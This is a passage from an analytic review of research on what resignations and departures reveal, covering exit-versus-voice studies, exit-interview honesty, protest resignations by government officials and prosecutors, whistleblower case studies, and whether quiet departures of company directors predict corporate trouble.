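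If the pattern is general, an engineer with a serious worry may speak up least in the months before she resigns, and her colleagues may assume she has accepted the situation. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because finding that nobody listens may lead her both to stop speaking up and to look for another job, without either change causing the other.

The newsroom experiment seems to conflict with this finding, because the students became more inclined both to leave and to speak up as their treatment got worse. Both findings can be true, since worsening conditions may make everyone more inclined to complain for a while, and the people who have mentally left may still have the least to say at any given moment. Rusbult and colleagues tentatively suggested that responses come in a sequence, with patience more likely at the start than after someone has already tried speaking up.

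What counts as speaking up also matters. In *If You've Got Leaving on Your Mind*, Gardner, Van Iddekinge and Hom (2018) collected descriptions of how people had changed in the months before they resigned, and reduced these to 13 signs that a manager could look for. Most are forms of neglect, such as putting in less effort, leaving early and avoiding long-term commitments, but they also include complaining more often about the job and the boss. An employee who is about to leave may well make fewer suggestions and complain more, since she won't be there to benefit from her suggestions and has little to lose by complaining.

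Burris and Detert returned to the question in 2013 with Elizabeth McClean, in *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?* This time they compared whole work units to see whether those where staff spoke up more later lost more people. Such units did when managers were unwilling to change things or lacked the influence and resources to do it, but not when managers were willing and able. Speaking up can therefore lead employees to leave by showing them that nothing will change.

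In an organization that prides itself on listening, a department head who hears every complaint sympathetically but has no say over the budget may lose more people, at least for a time, than one who discourages complaints. The comparison has a weakness, because the people who leave a department may not be the ones who complained. Some may be quiet colleagues who saw someone else complain without result.

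### How people hand in their notice

In *Saying Goodbye* (2016), Anthony Klotz and Mark Bolino studied how people resign after deciding to leave. They found seven styles, defined by what leavers do and what they tell their employer.

| Style | What the leaver does | Share of resignations |
|---|---|---|
| By the book | Meets the manager, explains why, and gives normal notice | 31% |
| Perfunctory | Gives notice in a short meeting, without a reason | 29% |
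| Bridge burning | Insults or harms the organization or its people on the way out | 10% |
| Grateful goodbye | Thanks the employer and offers to help with the handover | 9% |
| Avoidant | Lets colleagues or the personnel department know, and not the boss | 9% |
| In the loop | Tells the manager in advance that she is thinking of leaving | 8% |
| Impulsive | Walks out and doesn't come back | 4% |

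Bridge burning and other damaging styles of resigning were more common among people who felt that their boss or employer had treated them badly, so someone who storms out probably has a grievance. But a person with a grievance may still leave quietly because she wants a reference, likes her colleagues, or has signed an agreement that limits what she can say.

The perfunctory resignations matter most for interpreting an unexplained departure. Nearly three in ten leavers give no reason even to their own manager, in ordinary jobs where most have nothing to expose. If 29% of people who leave for ordinary reasons keep those reasons from their manager, then even if everyone who leaves over a danger does the same, silence toward the manager would be only about 3.4 times as likely from someone worried about a danger. Hardly anyone who leaves an ordinary job explains the decision publicly, so for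 public silence the ratio falls to about 1.

Resigning in a damaging way also doesn't reliably show that an employee is protesting. A waiter who burns bridges by throwing his apron at the chef may have objected only to the rota. A protest resignation can be polite, with a month's notice and a careful letter sent to a newspaper on the last day.

### Do leavers tell the truth in exit interviews?

Many employers ask departing staff why they are leaving, usually in a meeting with the personnel department shortly before their last day. The best-known check on the answers is Joseph Zarandona and Michael Camuso's *A Study of Exit Interviews* (1985), which compared the reasons people gave when they left with the reasons they gave 18 months later.

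| Main reason for leaving | At the exit interview | 18 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and benefits | 38% | 12% |
| Supervision | 4% | 24% |

Salary was the most convenient reason to give, since it offends nobody. The figures also set a lower limit on how many people held something back. If the two rounds reached the same people, then at least 20 of the 24 in every hundred who eventually blamed a supervisor, or five in six, had named something else at the interview. The proportion would be higher if any of the four who blamed a supervisor at first had later changed their minds.

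An earlier study found a similar pattern. Joel Lefkowitz and Myron Katz reported in 1969 that the reasons recorded when employees left often differed from those the same people gave on a later questionnaire. The obvious explanation for both findings is that departing employees protect themselves. They need a reference, they may want to come back, and the personnel department may pass on what they say to the supervisor they are complaining about. Once they are settled elsewhere, they risk less by being honest.

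The numbers alone can't rule out other explanations. Memories change over 18 months, and someone whose new job pays no better may stop believing she left for the money and blame her old supervisor instead. People with a grudge may also be more willing to answer a follow-up. The later answers are probably more accurate on the whole, but an employer shouldn't assume they are correct whenever they differ from the earlier ones.

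Both studies are also decades old, and they deal with supervision and pay. Leavers are probably even more reluctant to tell the personnel department that they are leaving because the firm falsifies its safety tests, since that is an accusation and may have legal consequences. But someone who has already argued the point for a year may have no reason left to hide it from the company, only from the public. The reasons that company directors give when they resign are open to the same doubt.

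This does show that an organization can sincerely misreport why its staff are leaving. In Zarandona and Camuso's case, a personnel department that tallied its interviews would have told the board that pay was the problem and that almost nobody minded the supervisors. A spokesman could then have repeated this error to a journalist in good faith.

### Whom the surveys miss

Most of the research described here measures what people say they intend to do. Rodger Griffeth, Peter Hom and Stefan Gaertner (2000) combined the results of many turnover studies and found a correlation of about 0.38 between intending to quit and quitting, which means intentions account for about 14% of the variation in actual quitting. Many people who say they intend to leave end up staying, and some leave without having said they would. Intention was still one of the best predictors in the analysis.

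Questionnaires can also lump together different kinds of leaving. The American federal government's staff survey avoids this by asking employees who are thinking of leaving whether they want another federal job, a job outside government, or retirement. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty with Multiple Exit Options* (Whitford and Lee, 2015) also separates such routes in its study of the federal workforce. The distinction is useful outside government too. A forester who moves to a different agency because of a logging policy has rejected the policy but not public service, while one who joins a timber company may have rejected neither.

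A more serious gap is that employers and unions mostly survey the people who have stayed. Suppose 20 people in an office of 100 strongly object to a new policy. Twelve of them resign, and nobody replaces them. The next annual survey reaches the remaining 88, of whom 8 object, so the proportion of objectors falls from 20% to 9% even though nobody has changed their mind. Management could cite the survey as evidence that staff were coming round, and anyone who had only the two percentages could not tell whether that was true.

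Researchers studying moral and political objection have mostly had to use smaller samples and longer conversations. In *Extending Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Taggart and Bedwell (2023) asked staff at four American agencies that manage public land what they did when they disagreed with policy from above. The interviews ran from August 2019 to July 2020, when many employees believed that the administration was working against the stewardship of that land. They had often joined because they believed in their agency's mission, which makes them a better comparison for a safety researcher than a student decoding shorthand.

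The employees described a wider range of responses than the four categories allow. Some asked to move to another project within the agency, a small exit that no outsider would notice. Some did exactly what the policy required and nothing more, and some worked harder than before. Others had seen colleagues sabotage a policy by obstructing it. Anonymous employees aired complaints through unofficial Twitter accounts. Senior staff described more ways of dissenting than junior staff did. A conflict between conscience and job can weigh heavily on people who don't feel able to leave, and one person said that some colleagues had considered suicide.

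The study can't show how common any of this is. Taggart and Bedwell invited 107 people and interviewed 12, and they acknowledged that those who agreed had probably felt the conflict more than most. They noticed that people talked more readily about other people's rule-breaking than their own. Many described the interview as cathartic, because someone had finally listened.

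## Case histories of officials and whistleblowers

Questionnaires mostly reach current staff. For their book *Resignation in Protest* (1975), the political scientist Edward Weisband and the law professor Thomas Franck instead studied people who had left. They traced senior American officials who resigned between 1900 and 1970 and checked which of them had protested in public. The diplomat Martin Herz gave the book's main figures in his review for the Foreign Service Journal (1975).

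### Senior officials in Washington and London

Weisband and Franck counted resignations by senior White House staff and by federal department officials of the rank of assistant secretary or higher. They excluded anyone who seemed to have resigned because of illness or age, which left 389 people who had gone by choice and could expect good careers afterwards. They found public protest by only 34 of them (8.7%). A similar screening in Britain produced 78 people, of whom 42 (54%) had publicly protested against a government policy.

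The two authors then looked at who later returned to a full-time government post at least as senior as the old one.

| | How they left | Number | Later returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Public protest | 34 | 1 (3%) |
| United States | No public protest | 355 | 73 (21%) |
| Britain | Public protest | 42 | 19 (45%) |
| Britain | No public protest | 36 | 15 (42%) |

If protest had made no difference in America, about seven of the 34 protesters would have returned. Fewer did, and a gap that wide would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times. In Britain, protesters were as likely to return as others who left. Weisband and Franck concluded that Americans keep quiet because they face worse consequences for speaking up. The figures are consistent with this but don't prove it, because some of the American protesters may not have wanted to return.

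A British minister who resigns usually keeps a seat in Parliament, and so keeps an audience and a career. An American appointee goes back to a law firm or a university, and the newspapers soon lose interest. The American therefore loses more personally by resigning (a higher *C*) and has a smaller chance of changing anything (a lower *q*). Weisband and Franck proposed amending the constitution so that presidents would have to choose their cabinets from Congress.

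The 355 Americans who didn't speak up include people who left for money, boredom or a professorship, and the count doesn't separate them from people who left over a policy. If one in twenty of the 355 had objected to something, about two-thirds of all the objectors spoke up, but if one in five had, only about a third did. The figures do give a minimum. Even if every quiet resigner had secretly objected, 54% of the British objectors and 9% of the American ones would have spoken up. An unexplained resignation was therefore a fairly good sign in London that the minister had no quarrel with the government, but a much weaker sign in Washington.

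Weisband and Franck also argued that an official who sees serious wrongdoing may stay if she can reduce the harm, or leave and protest, but that leaving silently, or with a false assurance that all is well, may be "the least ethically defensible course of all". They exempted career civil servants, whose job is to serve whichever party wins. Herz objected that an official may find a policy distasteful or ineffective without being sure that it is evil, and may just want no part in it. Near the end of the book, Weisband and Franck conceded that a government full of people ready to sacrifice their careers would be harder to run and more dangerous.

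### The doubters over Vietnam

Weisband and Franck were hardest on the officials who opposed the Vietnam War in private, kept their posts, and eventually resigned without mentioning the war. James Thomson had already tried to explain such behavior in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), which described what he had seen as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House between 1961 and 1966.

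Thomson called one part of it "the domestication of dissenters". The dissenter wants to stay in the group and his colleagues want a clear conscience, so they give him the role of dissenter. George Ball, the undersecretary of state, fits the devil's advocate in Hirschman's account. Each time he was heard, Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right and his colleagues could feel that they had heard the other side, and the escalation continued. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he had enjoyed it when his own boss called him his "favorite dove".

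The "effectiveness" trap also helped keep officials silent. An official's influence depends on whether colleagues think him effective, and he fears that each objection will reduce it. So he gives way on one issue in order to be heard on the next. Because the same reasoning applies to every new issue, it never gives him a reason to speak. It also keeps him from resigning, since he would lose his influence by leaving.

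In Thomson's account, doubters who had stayed partly to restrain the policy spent much of their time defending it. Their superiors assigned them to calm the critics because they understood them. A senior colleague who had dealt with Indochina since 1954 spent three-quarters of his working time on letters, speeches and meetings with delegations of Quakers, clergymen, academics and housewives. Thomson himself had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

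This is one man's recollection, and Thomson allowed that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner. Ball told Weisband and Franck that his main responsibility was Western Europe, that Vietnam took perhaps 5% of his time, and that he saw no reason to resign over a policy that wasn't his. Herz thought Ball should have spoken more clearly and left. He objected that Ball had talked of "probing the possibilities of a deal with Viet Cong elements" when he should have admitted what his advice would really mean. If Herz is right, Ball's wish to keep his place in the discussions changed what he said as well as how his colleagues heard it.

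It is just as hard to tell whether a public break would have helped. Weisband and Franck thought that Ball or Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, could have given the war's opponents respectable leaders. Herz replied that the opponents had not lacked information, and that even the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the war that Daniel Ellsberg leaked in 1971, changed few minds.

Outsiders can badly misjudge why an official left, as the case of Charles Frankel shows. Frankel, an assistant secretary of state, resigned in November 1967. According to the newspaper report *Official Resigns in Dismay*, his letter mentioned only a wish to return to private life. His associates told reporters that the Vietnam War had dismayed him, but that Congress had disappointed him more by refusing money for cultural attachés abroad. An outsider who assumed he had resigned only over the war would have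 missed his main reason.

Other officials did protest when the war widened. Morton Halperin resigned as a consultant to the National Security Council in May 1970 over President Nixon's policy in Southeast Asia (The Harvard Crimson). The Intercept (2017) describes the resignations over the invasion of Cambodia as the last such wave, apart from the Watergate resignations of 1973, until several young diplomats left the State Department in the early 1990s. One possible reason for the difference is that an invasion happens on a particular day, so officials have an obvious moment to leave, which they lack when a war grows slowly.

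### Career staff under Reagan

Marissa Golden used interviews and the categories of exit, voice, loyalty and neglect to study how career civil servants, who serve under successive presidents, responded to the Reagan administration. According to Taggart and Bedwell's summary of her 1992 article, she argued that the usual picture, in which civil servants either cooperate with elected leaders or resist them, was too simple. Their reactions depended on the agency, particularly its ideology, dominant profession, team spirit and history, and the confidence of its career staff.

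If she is right, the same order could lead staff to resign in one office and obey in another, even if both groups disliked it equally. Someone who compares the number of departures at two organizations needs to know how staff at each usually respond to orders they dislike.

Golden's argument also bears on Thomson's. Taggart and Bedwell build on Rosemary O'Leary's case studies of dissenting public employees. O'Leary advises managers to listen and to create several channels for dissent. Ball had a channel and a polite hearing, but his objections seem never to have changed a decision. Whether objections have ever changed a decision is probably the best thing to ask before calling any such channel a success.

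### The prosecutors who resigned in February 2025

Lawyers owe duties to the court as well as to their superiors, and this mattered a good deal in a federal case in Manhattan in 2025. In September 2024 a grand jury indicted New York's mayor, Eric Adams, on five counts that included bribery and wire fraud. On 10 February 2025 Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, ordered Danielle Sassoon, who led the federal prosecutors in Manhattan, to drop the case. He argued that her predecessor's conduct and the timing of the charges had tainted it, and that the prosecution kept Adams from helping with immigration enforcement. He wanted the charges dismissed "without prejudice", which meant prosecutors could bring them again later.

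Two days later Sassoon (2025), in *Resignation Letter of Danielle Sassoon*, told the attorney general, Pam Bondi, that she could not make these arguments in good faith. She asked for a meeting and offered to resign if Bondi would neither meet her nor reconsider. Despite its title, the letter was an attempt at voice, backed by a threat of exit. Her actual resignation, on 13 February, was two sentences long, amNewYork reported. Reporters soon obtained the longer letter, and pages such as The Hill's *Read* shared it with the public. If nobody had given it to reporters, outsiders would have had only the short resignation and its suspicious timing to go on.

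Five Justice Department lawyers in Washington resigned the same day, including the acting head of the Public Integrity Section, which prosecutes corrupt officials. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Order to Drop Adams Case Fuels Resignations in DC, NYC* (2025) reported the departures as a refusal to carry out the order. The public could have learned that from the resignations alone, but the letter also gave it specific claims to check. Much of the checking happened in court, where Judge Dale Ho had to decide in *United States of America v. Eric Adams* (2025) whether to allow the dismissal. Some also came from Bove's reply, published as *Letter from Acting Deputy Attorney General Emil Bove III to U.S. Attorney* (2025).

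| What Sassoon wrote | What outsiders could find out |
|---|---|
| Bove ordered the dismissal for reasons unrelated to the strength of the case. | Bove's memo of 10 February says that the department had not assessed the evidence. He confirmed in court that the copies were authentic. |
| The charges came early enough before the election to comply with department policy. | Ho compared the timing with department guidelines and earlier corruption cases, and agreed. |
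| At a meeting on 31 January, Bove rebuked a prosecutor for taking notes and had the notes collected. | Bove confirmed that he had questioned the note-taking, and said the conversation was about leaks. He did not mention collecting the notes. |
| Adams's lawyers offered what amounted to a trade: help with immigration enforcement if the case went away. | The lawyers and Bove denied it. Ho had the lawyers' follow-up letter, which listed ways Adams could help, and wrote that everything "smacks of a bargain". |
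| Adams committed the crimes. | Nobody could find out, because there was no trial. |

The table is ordered roughly from claims that an outsider could verify to one that an outsider has to take on trust. Outsiders also have to take on trust Bove's claim that Sassoon had earlier acknowledged in writing that there was no trade, since Ho noted that the letter Bove was relying on had never become public.

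Part of the dispute was about principle, which documents could not settle. Bove's memo of 10 February had compared dropping the case to the release of the arms dealer Viktor Bout in a prisoner exchange. Sassoon objected that the Bout exchange was a bargain between two countries, whereas Adams was offering to do something the law already required of him. Bove replied the next day that prosecutors have no right to overrule an elected president, and that Sassoon's office had helped carry out Bout's release, whatever its members thought of it.

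Her letter also made it easier for colleagues to speak. In his own resignation letter, Hagan Scotten, a prosecutor on the case, could simply say that he agreed with her reasons. He began by correcting the impression that he had refused to file the motion, since nobody had asked him to. The correction makes him look less heroic, which is a good reason to believe the rest of the letter. *My Resignation Letter* (Crosswell, 2025) describes a video meeting on 14 February at which Bove ordered the remaining lawyers of the Public Integrity Section to name two people to sign the motion. A threat to leave can stop an order only if nobody who stays is willing to carry it out, and one lawyer in the section eventually agreed to file the motion.

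In April Ho permanently ended the prosecution that Sassoon had resigned to defend. He found no evidence that the prosecutors had improper motives, but he refused to let the department keep the option of recharging Adams, which Sassoon had called an implicit threat. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) noted that this spared Adams from having to govern in a way that pleased the president. Ho had Sassoon's letter because groups of outsiders, including former judges, had attached it to their briefs, but it's impossible to say how much it influenced him, since the order itself raised the same worry. He also explained that a court cannot force the government to prosecute.

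A written order, a public court file, and a judge whose permission the government needed made conditions unusually good for a protest resignation. A chemist who leaves a plant or a researcher who leaves an AI company and says why has nothing like that.

The prosecutors were part of a larger group of federal officials who resigned in protest. *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, by the watchdog organization CREW, counts 72 who had done so publicly since January 2025. That is more than twice the number Weisband and Franck found in seventy years, but they counted only the top ranks, while CREW included lower ones. CREW relied on resignation letters, news reports and other public information, so its count omits officials who left over the same kind of order and told nobody.

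### Thirty whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied what a government office for AI whistleblowers could learn from other industries. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers, and one from Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, collecting facts from interviews and press reports. When they couldn't establish a fact, they gave a range.

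Of the 30 whistleblowers, 15 first reported the wrongdoing to someone inside the organization and 15 to someone outside. By their last report, at least 25 had gone outside, including at least ten of the 15 who started inside. This matches an earlier study of whistleblowers by Wim Vandekerckhove and Arron Phillips. When the public first hears of a problem this way, managers have often already heard of it.

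Only four of the 30 whistleblowers (13%) sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57%, helped those of 17 to 30%, and made little difference to the rest. Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67%, most often by harassment or unjust dismissal. The career figures are harder to interpret than Weisband and Franck's because they lack a comparison group of people who saw the same wrongdoing and kept quiet.

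Beri and Baker also recorded whether people spoke while they still had the job, and at least 23 of the 30 (77%) did. Two of the others, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's fraud, and Erin Brockovich, who challenged a gas company, never worked for the organizations they exposed. So at most five people waited until they had left. Perhaps people who leave rarely speak, because they have lost access to documents and want to get on with a new job. Or perhaps people who speak years later, about something they can no longer prove, rarely become famous enough to be listed. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, but either way there is little reason to rely on former employees as the main source of warnings.

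The sample contains only people whose reports got through and became well known. Beri and Baker think this is partly why so few were anonymous, since a named whistleblower makes a better story. With only 30 cases, the true share of anonymous people on those lists could be anywhere from about 4% to 31%.

Weisband and Franck began with everyone who resigned but mostly couldn't see why. The collections by CREW and by Beri and Baker include only people who told someone why they objected. A woman who leaves over a danger but gives a personal reason would be one of the 355 in the first collection and would not appear in the other two, so any estimate from those two of how often objectors speak will be too high. Missing cases also make the career figures unreliable, in a direction that is hard to guess. Dramatic retaliation helps to make a case famous, which would make speaking look more dangerous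 than it is. But someone whose employer silenced her early, with a lawsuit or a settlement, probably never made the list, which would have the opposite effect.

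## Do quiet resignations of company directors predict trouble?

Economists who study company boards get around the gaps in the case collections by looking at what happens to a company in the year or two after directors leave. They pay little attention to what the departing directors say.

A board of directors oversees a company's managers on behalf of the shareholders. Some directors are executives of the company, while *independent* directors don't work there and have no business ties to it. Independent directors are the best-measured example of people who leave quietly. They see inside the company because they review its accounts and question its managers. Their departures can also be tracked, because listed American companies name their directors in a proxy statement sent to shareholders before each annual meeting. A researcher can compare two years' statements to see who has left, then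 check whether the company later had to correct its accounts, whether shareholders sued it, and what happened to its share price.

### Which departures are surprises

In *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (2015; journal version 2017), Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz followed 16,497 independent directors at 2,282 American firms from 1999 to 2010. An average of 7.5% left each year, for a total of 7,154 departures. Many were retirements. About 44% of the leavers were 70 or older, against 14% of those who stayed, and in 2004 about two-thirds of S&P 500 companies made outside directors retire at 70 or 72. A simple count of departures would therefore reflect directors' ages as much as anything happening at the firm.

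The researchers defined a surprise departure in three ways. The crudest definition counts every departure before the age of 70, or 56% of the total. The other two use a statistical model, a Cox proportional hazards regression, to estimate how much each characteristic changes a director's risk of leaving. Being over 69 roughly tripled the risk, and missing more than a quarter of the previous year's meetings doubled it. A new seat on another board raised it by 21%, and a recent change of chief executive by 26%. Sitting on the audit committee, which checks the accounts, lowered it by 12%. The model uses these figures to estimate each director's probability of staying, and a departure counts as a surprise if that probability was above 75%.

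One version of the model uses only facts about the director. The fuller version adds facts about the firm, including its recent profits and share price, so that when a firm pushes out a director after a bad year, the departure is less likely to count as a surprise. About 30% of departures were surprises under either version.

The researchers describe the probability as the chance that a director stays one more year, but it is probably the chance of staying from appointment through that year, which falls with every year of service. By their own figures, about 80% of directors over 69 stayed in any given year, and younger ones stayed more often, so nearly every departure would be a surprise under their description. If the second reading is right, a surprise departure typically means a director leaving within a few years of joining, well before retirement age.

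### How much more trouble follows

Fahlenbrach and colleagues then looked for four kinds of trouble in the 12 months after a departure. The first was a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, though they counted only those involving signs of intent or fraud, or an investigation by a regulator. The second was a shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud. The third was a collapse in the share price, meaning a month at least three standard deviations worse than the average of the previous two years. The fourth was a takeover that investors reacted badly to. The table applies the results from their fuller model to 1,000 firms.

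| Trouble within 12 months | Firms affected in an average year | Extra firms affected after a surprise departure | Firms with a surprise departure but no such trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement involving irregularities | 16 | 4 | 980 |
| Shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud | 38 | 9 | 953 |
| Collapse in the share price | 138 | 13 | 849 |
| Any of these, or a badly received takeover | 188 | 31 | 781 |

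In relative terms, restatements and lawsuits each become about a quarter more common, and share-price collapses about 9% more common. But 781 of the 1,000 firms that lose a director unexpectedly have none of the four kinds of trouble in the following year, and 188 of the 219 that do would have had it anyway. A surprise departure is only about 1.2 times as probable at a firm heading for trouble as at one that isn't.

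Expected departures did not predict trouble. Across all departures, the increase in trouble was under one percentage point and could have been chance. Anyone trying to learn from a director's resignation therefore first needs to know whether the director was due to leave anyway.

Over the following year, the shares of firms with surprise departures also did worse than those of firms where no independent director had left. The gap was 0.26 to 0.40 percentage points a month after the usual adjustments for risk, or roughly 3 to 5% over the year. After two years, annual profits as a share of assets had fallen by about 0.7 percentage points more than at similar firms. This was a modest decline, since these firms typically earned 12 or 13% of assets a year.

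Investors seemed to notice only part of this when the news came out. The researchers examined 361 announcements from 2005 onwards, excluding the financial crisis and any that coincided with other company news. Share prices fell by about half a percent on average around surprise departures and rose slightly around expected ones. Only two of the roughly 160 directors who left unexpectedly cited a disagreement with management, and most of the others gave no reason or a personal one, such as having too many commitments.

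Gocek (2017), in *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?*, a digest of the published article for investors, notes that the link holds only on average and depends entirely on the model of expected departures. The researchers could have asked former directors why they left, or used press reports. They avoided press reports because newspapers seldom cover a director's departure, and usually do so because the director is famous. According to Gocek, the researchers acknowledge other plausible explanations, such as directors leaving over a basic disagreement about company policy. He adds that, in the published article, worse performance tended to follow the rare cases where several directors left unexpectedly at once.

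### Did the directors foresee the trouble or cause it?

A director who expects problems in the company's accounts to surface has a reason to leave. Outside directors of firms that restate their accounts or face a fraud suit tend to lose seats on other boards, and a company in difficulty also takes up more of their time. An executive on the same board would probably have to give up her job along with her seat, so she has more reason to stay and help fix the problem. On this explanation, the trouble, or the expectation of it, causes the departure.

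The departure could also cause the trouble. If the director who asked the awkward questions takes a university post and the company can't quickly replace her, the remaining directors may approve a bad takeover that she would have stopped.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by looking at directors who died. A director's death isn't a response to expected trouble, so if losing a director causes trouble, trouble should follow deaths too. They used 124 deaths as an *instrument*, which means that they estimated the effect of surprise departures from only those caused by a death. They found no statistically significant increase in trouble or fall in profits, and concluded that directors mostly leave because they see trouble coming.

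The test is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Losing a director to death was estimated to raise the chance of trouble by 17 percentage points, more than five times the 3 points estimated for surprise departures in general. The 17-point estimate wasn't statistically significant only because it was so imprecise, with a plausible range from a fall of 16 points to a rise of 50. Counting only sudden deaths gave an estimate of 3.6 points, which was close to the 3 points for surprise departures and also not significant. Neither estimate rules out that departures cause all of the extra trouble.

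The researchers acknowledged that the test might lack statistical power, so they tested each kind of trouble separately. The estimated effect of a death was slightly negative for lawsuits and restatements. But 124 firms would be expected to have only about two restatements and five lawsuits in an ordinary year, so a couple of cases more or fewer would change the result. For share-price collapses the effect was positive and weakly significant, and the researchers accepted that the departure itself might have caused the collapses.

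A simpler argument, based on timing, is more convincing. *The dark side of outside directors* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2010), an earlier version of the paper that used data from 1989 to 2004, notes that a company usually misstates its accounts well before it admits doing so. The false figures in a restatement, or the conduct behind a lawsuit, probably date from when the director was still on the board, so her leaving can't have caused them. It might have helped bring them to light, for example if a nervous colleague then asked for a review. This argument works well for restatements and lawsuits but helps little with a bad takeover or a collapse in the share price.

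The firm might also have pushed the director out. The 2010 paper checked this by looking at directors who left one board and joined another around the same time, since a firm is less likely to have fired someone other boards wanted. These directors tended to leave small, risky firms for larger and steadier ones. Other kinds of trouble still followed their departures, but share-price collapses were no more common.

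A surprise departure is a bad sign whether it causes trouble or results from it, so someone who only wants to forecast trouble doesn't need to know which. The distinction matters more to shareholders deciding what to do. If departures cause the trouble, shareholders should try to keep their directors or replace them quickly. If directors leave because of trouble they have already seen, keeping them helps only if they then do something about it.

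### Directors who criticize, plead busyness or leave quietly

Unlike the study by Fahlenbrach and colleagues, *Upheaval in the Boardroom* (Dewally and Peck, 2010) compared directors who criticized the firm with those who kept quiet. Dewally and Peck searched newspapers from 1990 to 2003 for outside directors who had publicly resigned and ended up with 52 announcements. They compared these with 52 randomly chosen firms where a director had left without a press announcement.

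Half of the public leavers, 26, said they were busy, mostly with other professional commitments. Dewally and Peck classed the other 26 as conflict cases. Twelve of these blamed uncooperative management, and seven cited an investigation or lawsuit, poor results, or a reduction in their own shareholding. The remaining seven gave no reason. The researchers counted them as conflicts because share prices fell by about 1% when they announced their departure. That may well be right, but about a quarter of the directors in the conflict group had not criticized anyone.

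| | Conflict (26) | Busy (26) | No public announcement (52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age of the leavers | 55 | 58 | 64 |
| Average years on the board | 7 | 6 | 15 |
| Share price around the announcement, against the market | −3.1% | +0.7% (may be chance) | No announcement |
| Firms that changed top managers within a year | 58% | 33% | 4% |
| Firms that adopted a defense against takeover | 35% | 8% | 6% |

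The directors who criticized their firms when they resigned tended to be finance professionals who had sat on the audit or pay committee. Their firms had weaker boards, falling profits and signs that managers had inflated the accounts. Dewally and Peck thought the directors who said they were too busy were probably telling the truth, since they had active careers and their firms showed no sign of overpaying the chief executive. Dewally and Peck took the unannounced departures to be ordinary retirements.

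After the critics left, their firms' shares beat the market by an average of 28% over six months. Dewally and Peck concluded that public criticism puts pressure on boards to act. The changes in management fit that view, but the share prices are weaker support. Seven of the 26 conflict firms left the stock exchange, at least two of them through bankruptcy, and the researchers assumed that these firms' shares matched the market from then on, which may have hidden some of the worst outcomes. After 12 months, the average gain was down to about 4% and could have been chance. Dewally and Peck acknowledged that some of the recovery may have been a rebound that would have happened anyway, since the conflict firms had trailed the market by 40% in the year before the resignation. They also considered that critics may have resigned because changes were already on the way, or that the critics had been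 blocking them.

The smaller study's benign account of quiet leavers is compatible with the larger study's finding that quiet departures predict trouble. A random sample of quiet leavers consists largely of retirees, whose departures did not predict trouble in the larger study either. And among 52 firms, an increase of three percentage points would be one or two extra firms in trouble, too few to distinguish from chance.

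### Are the stated reasons true?

In October 2008, during the financial crisis, Ford announced that two outside directors, the chairmen of Vodafone and Nokia, were leaving. Ford said that both had heavy responsibilities at their own companies and had recently begun to advise governments. This explanation was probably true, but a newspaper still treated the departures as a reason to question Ford's stability.

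Huang, Segal and colleagues, in *Do Outside Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth*, studied the reasons directors give for leaving. They expected directors to have good financial reasons to hide why they left, since they often still own shares in the company, do business with people connected to it, and want other boards to appoint them. They found that when directors gave no reason, or one that was ambiguous or impossible to check, the company tended to have performed poorly and to keep doing so. Share prices fell and analysts lowered their forecasts, though less so if the company reported good results at the same time or outsiders already knew a lot about it.

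Two of the four co-authors had earlier sorted 900 departures between 2004 and 2007 into four types of stated reason, one of which was disagreement. According to Fahlenbrach and colleagues, the risk of lawsuits rose after departures of every type, so a harmless stated reason was not reliable evidence that the departure was harmless. Directors were somewhat franker in a 2009 survey by the magazine *Corporate Board Member* and the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. Of those who had resigned from a board or planned to, 26% cited concern about their personal liability and reputation.

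Exit interviews raise the same suspicion, but weak results after a vague explanation don't prove that the director lied. Suppose a woman who sits on four boards is too busy and has to give one up. She chooses the company with falling sales, emergency meetings and a bad-tempered chairman. She can truthfully say that she is overcommitted, and her departure will still predict trouble. Her explanation is incomplete because it leaves out why she chose that board.

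### A rule that requires companies to disclose disagreements

American disclosure rules are meant to reveal why directors really leave. Listed companies must file a notice called Form 8-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, when something important happens between their regular reports. Before August 2004, a company had to disclose a dispute with a departing director only if the director asked it to. Since then, companies have had to report directors' departures within four business days.

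Item 5.02 of the form covers directors who resign, or refuse to stand for re-election, because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices. If an executive officer knows of the disagreement, the company must describe it briefly, file any letter the director has written about it, and give the director a chance to reply to the description. For any other resignation, the company only has to report that the director is leaving and when.

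The rule therefore misses a director who thinks the accounts look odd and leaves before arguing with anyone, because she has no disagreement that an officer could know about. It also works badly when a director argues for a year and then writes that she is leaving to spend more time with her family, because the company may prefer to accept that explanation.

Eckstein and Granov, in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* (2024), reviewed 54,404 of these notices from S&P 500 companies between 2016 and 2024. They found 3,825 resignations by directors and senior executives. Companies had attributed four of them, about one in a thousand, to a disagreement. In such rare cases the dispute was often already public, so investors learned little from the notice.

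The duty to disclose disagreements applies to directors and not to other executives, so some of the 3,825 could never have counted. But even if only a third were directors, the share would still be about 0.3%. The study also covers only very large companies. In a separate study, Anup Agrawal and Mark Chen found 181 directors who resigned in a dispute between 1994 and 2006, at 80 mostly small firms. Dewally and Peck, citing a draft of that study with 168 cases, report that more than 42% of them came from 2005 and 2006, right after the rule changed, so the rule seems to have brought some disputes into the open.

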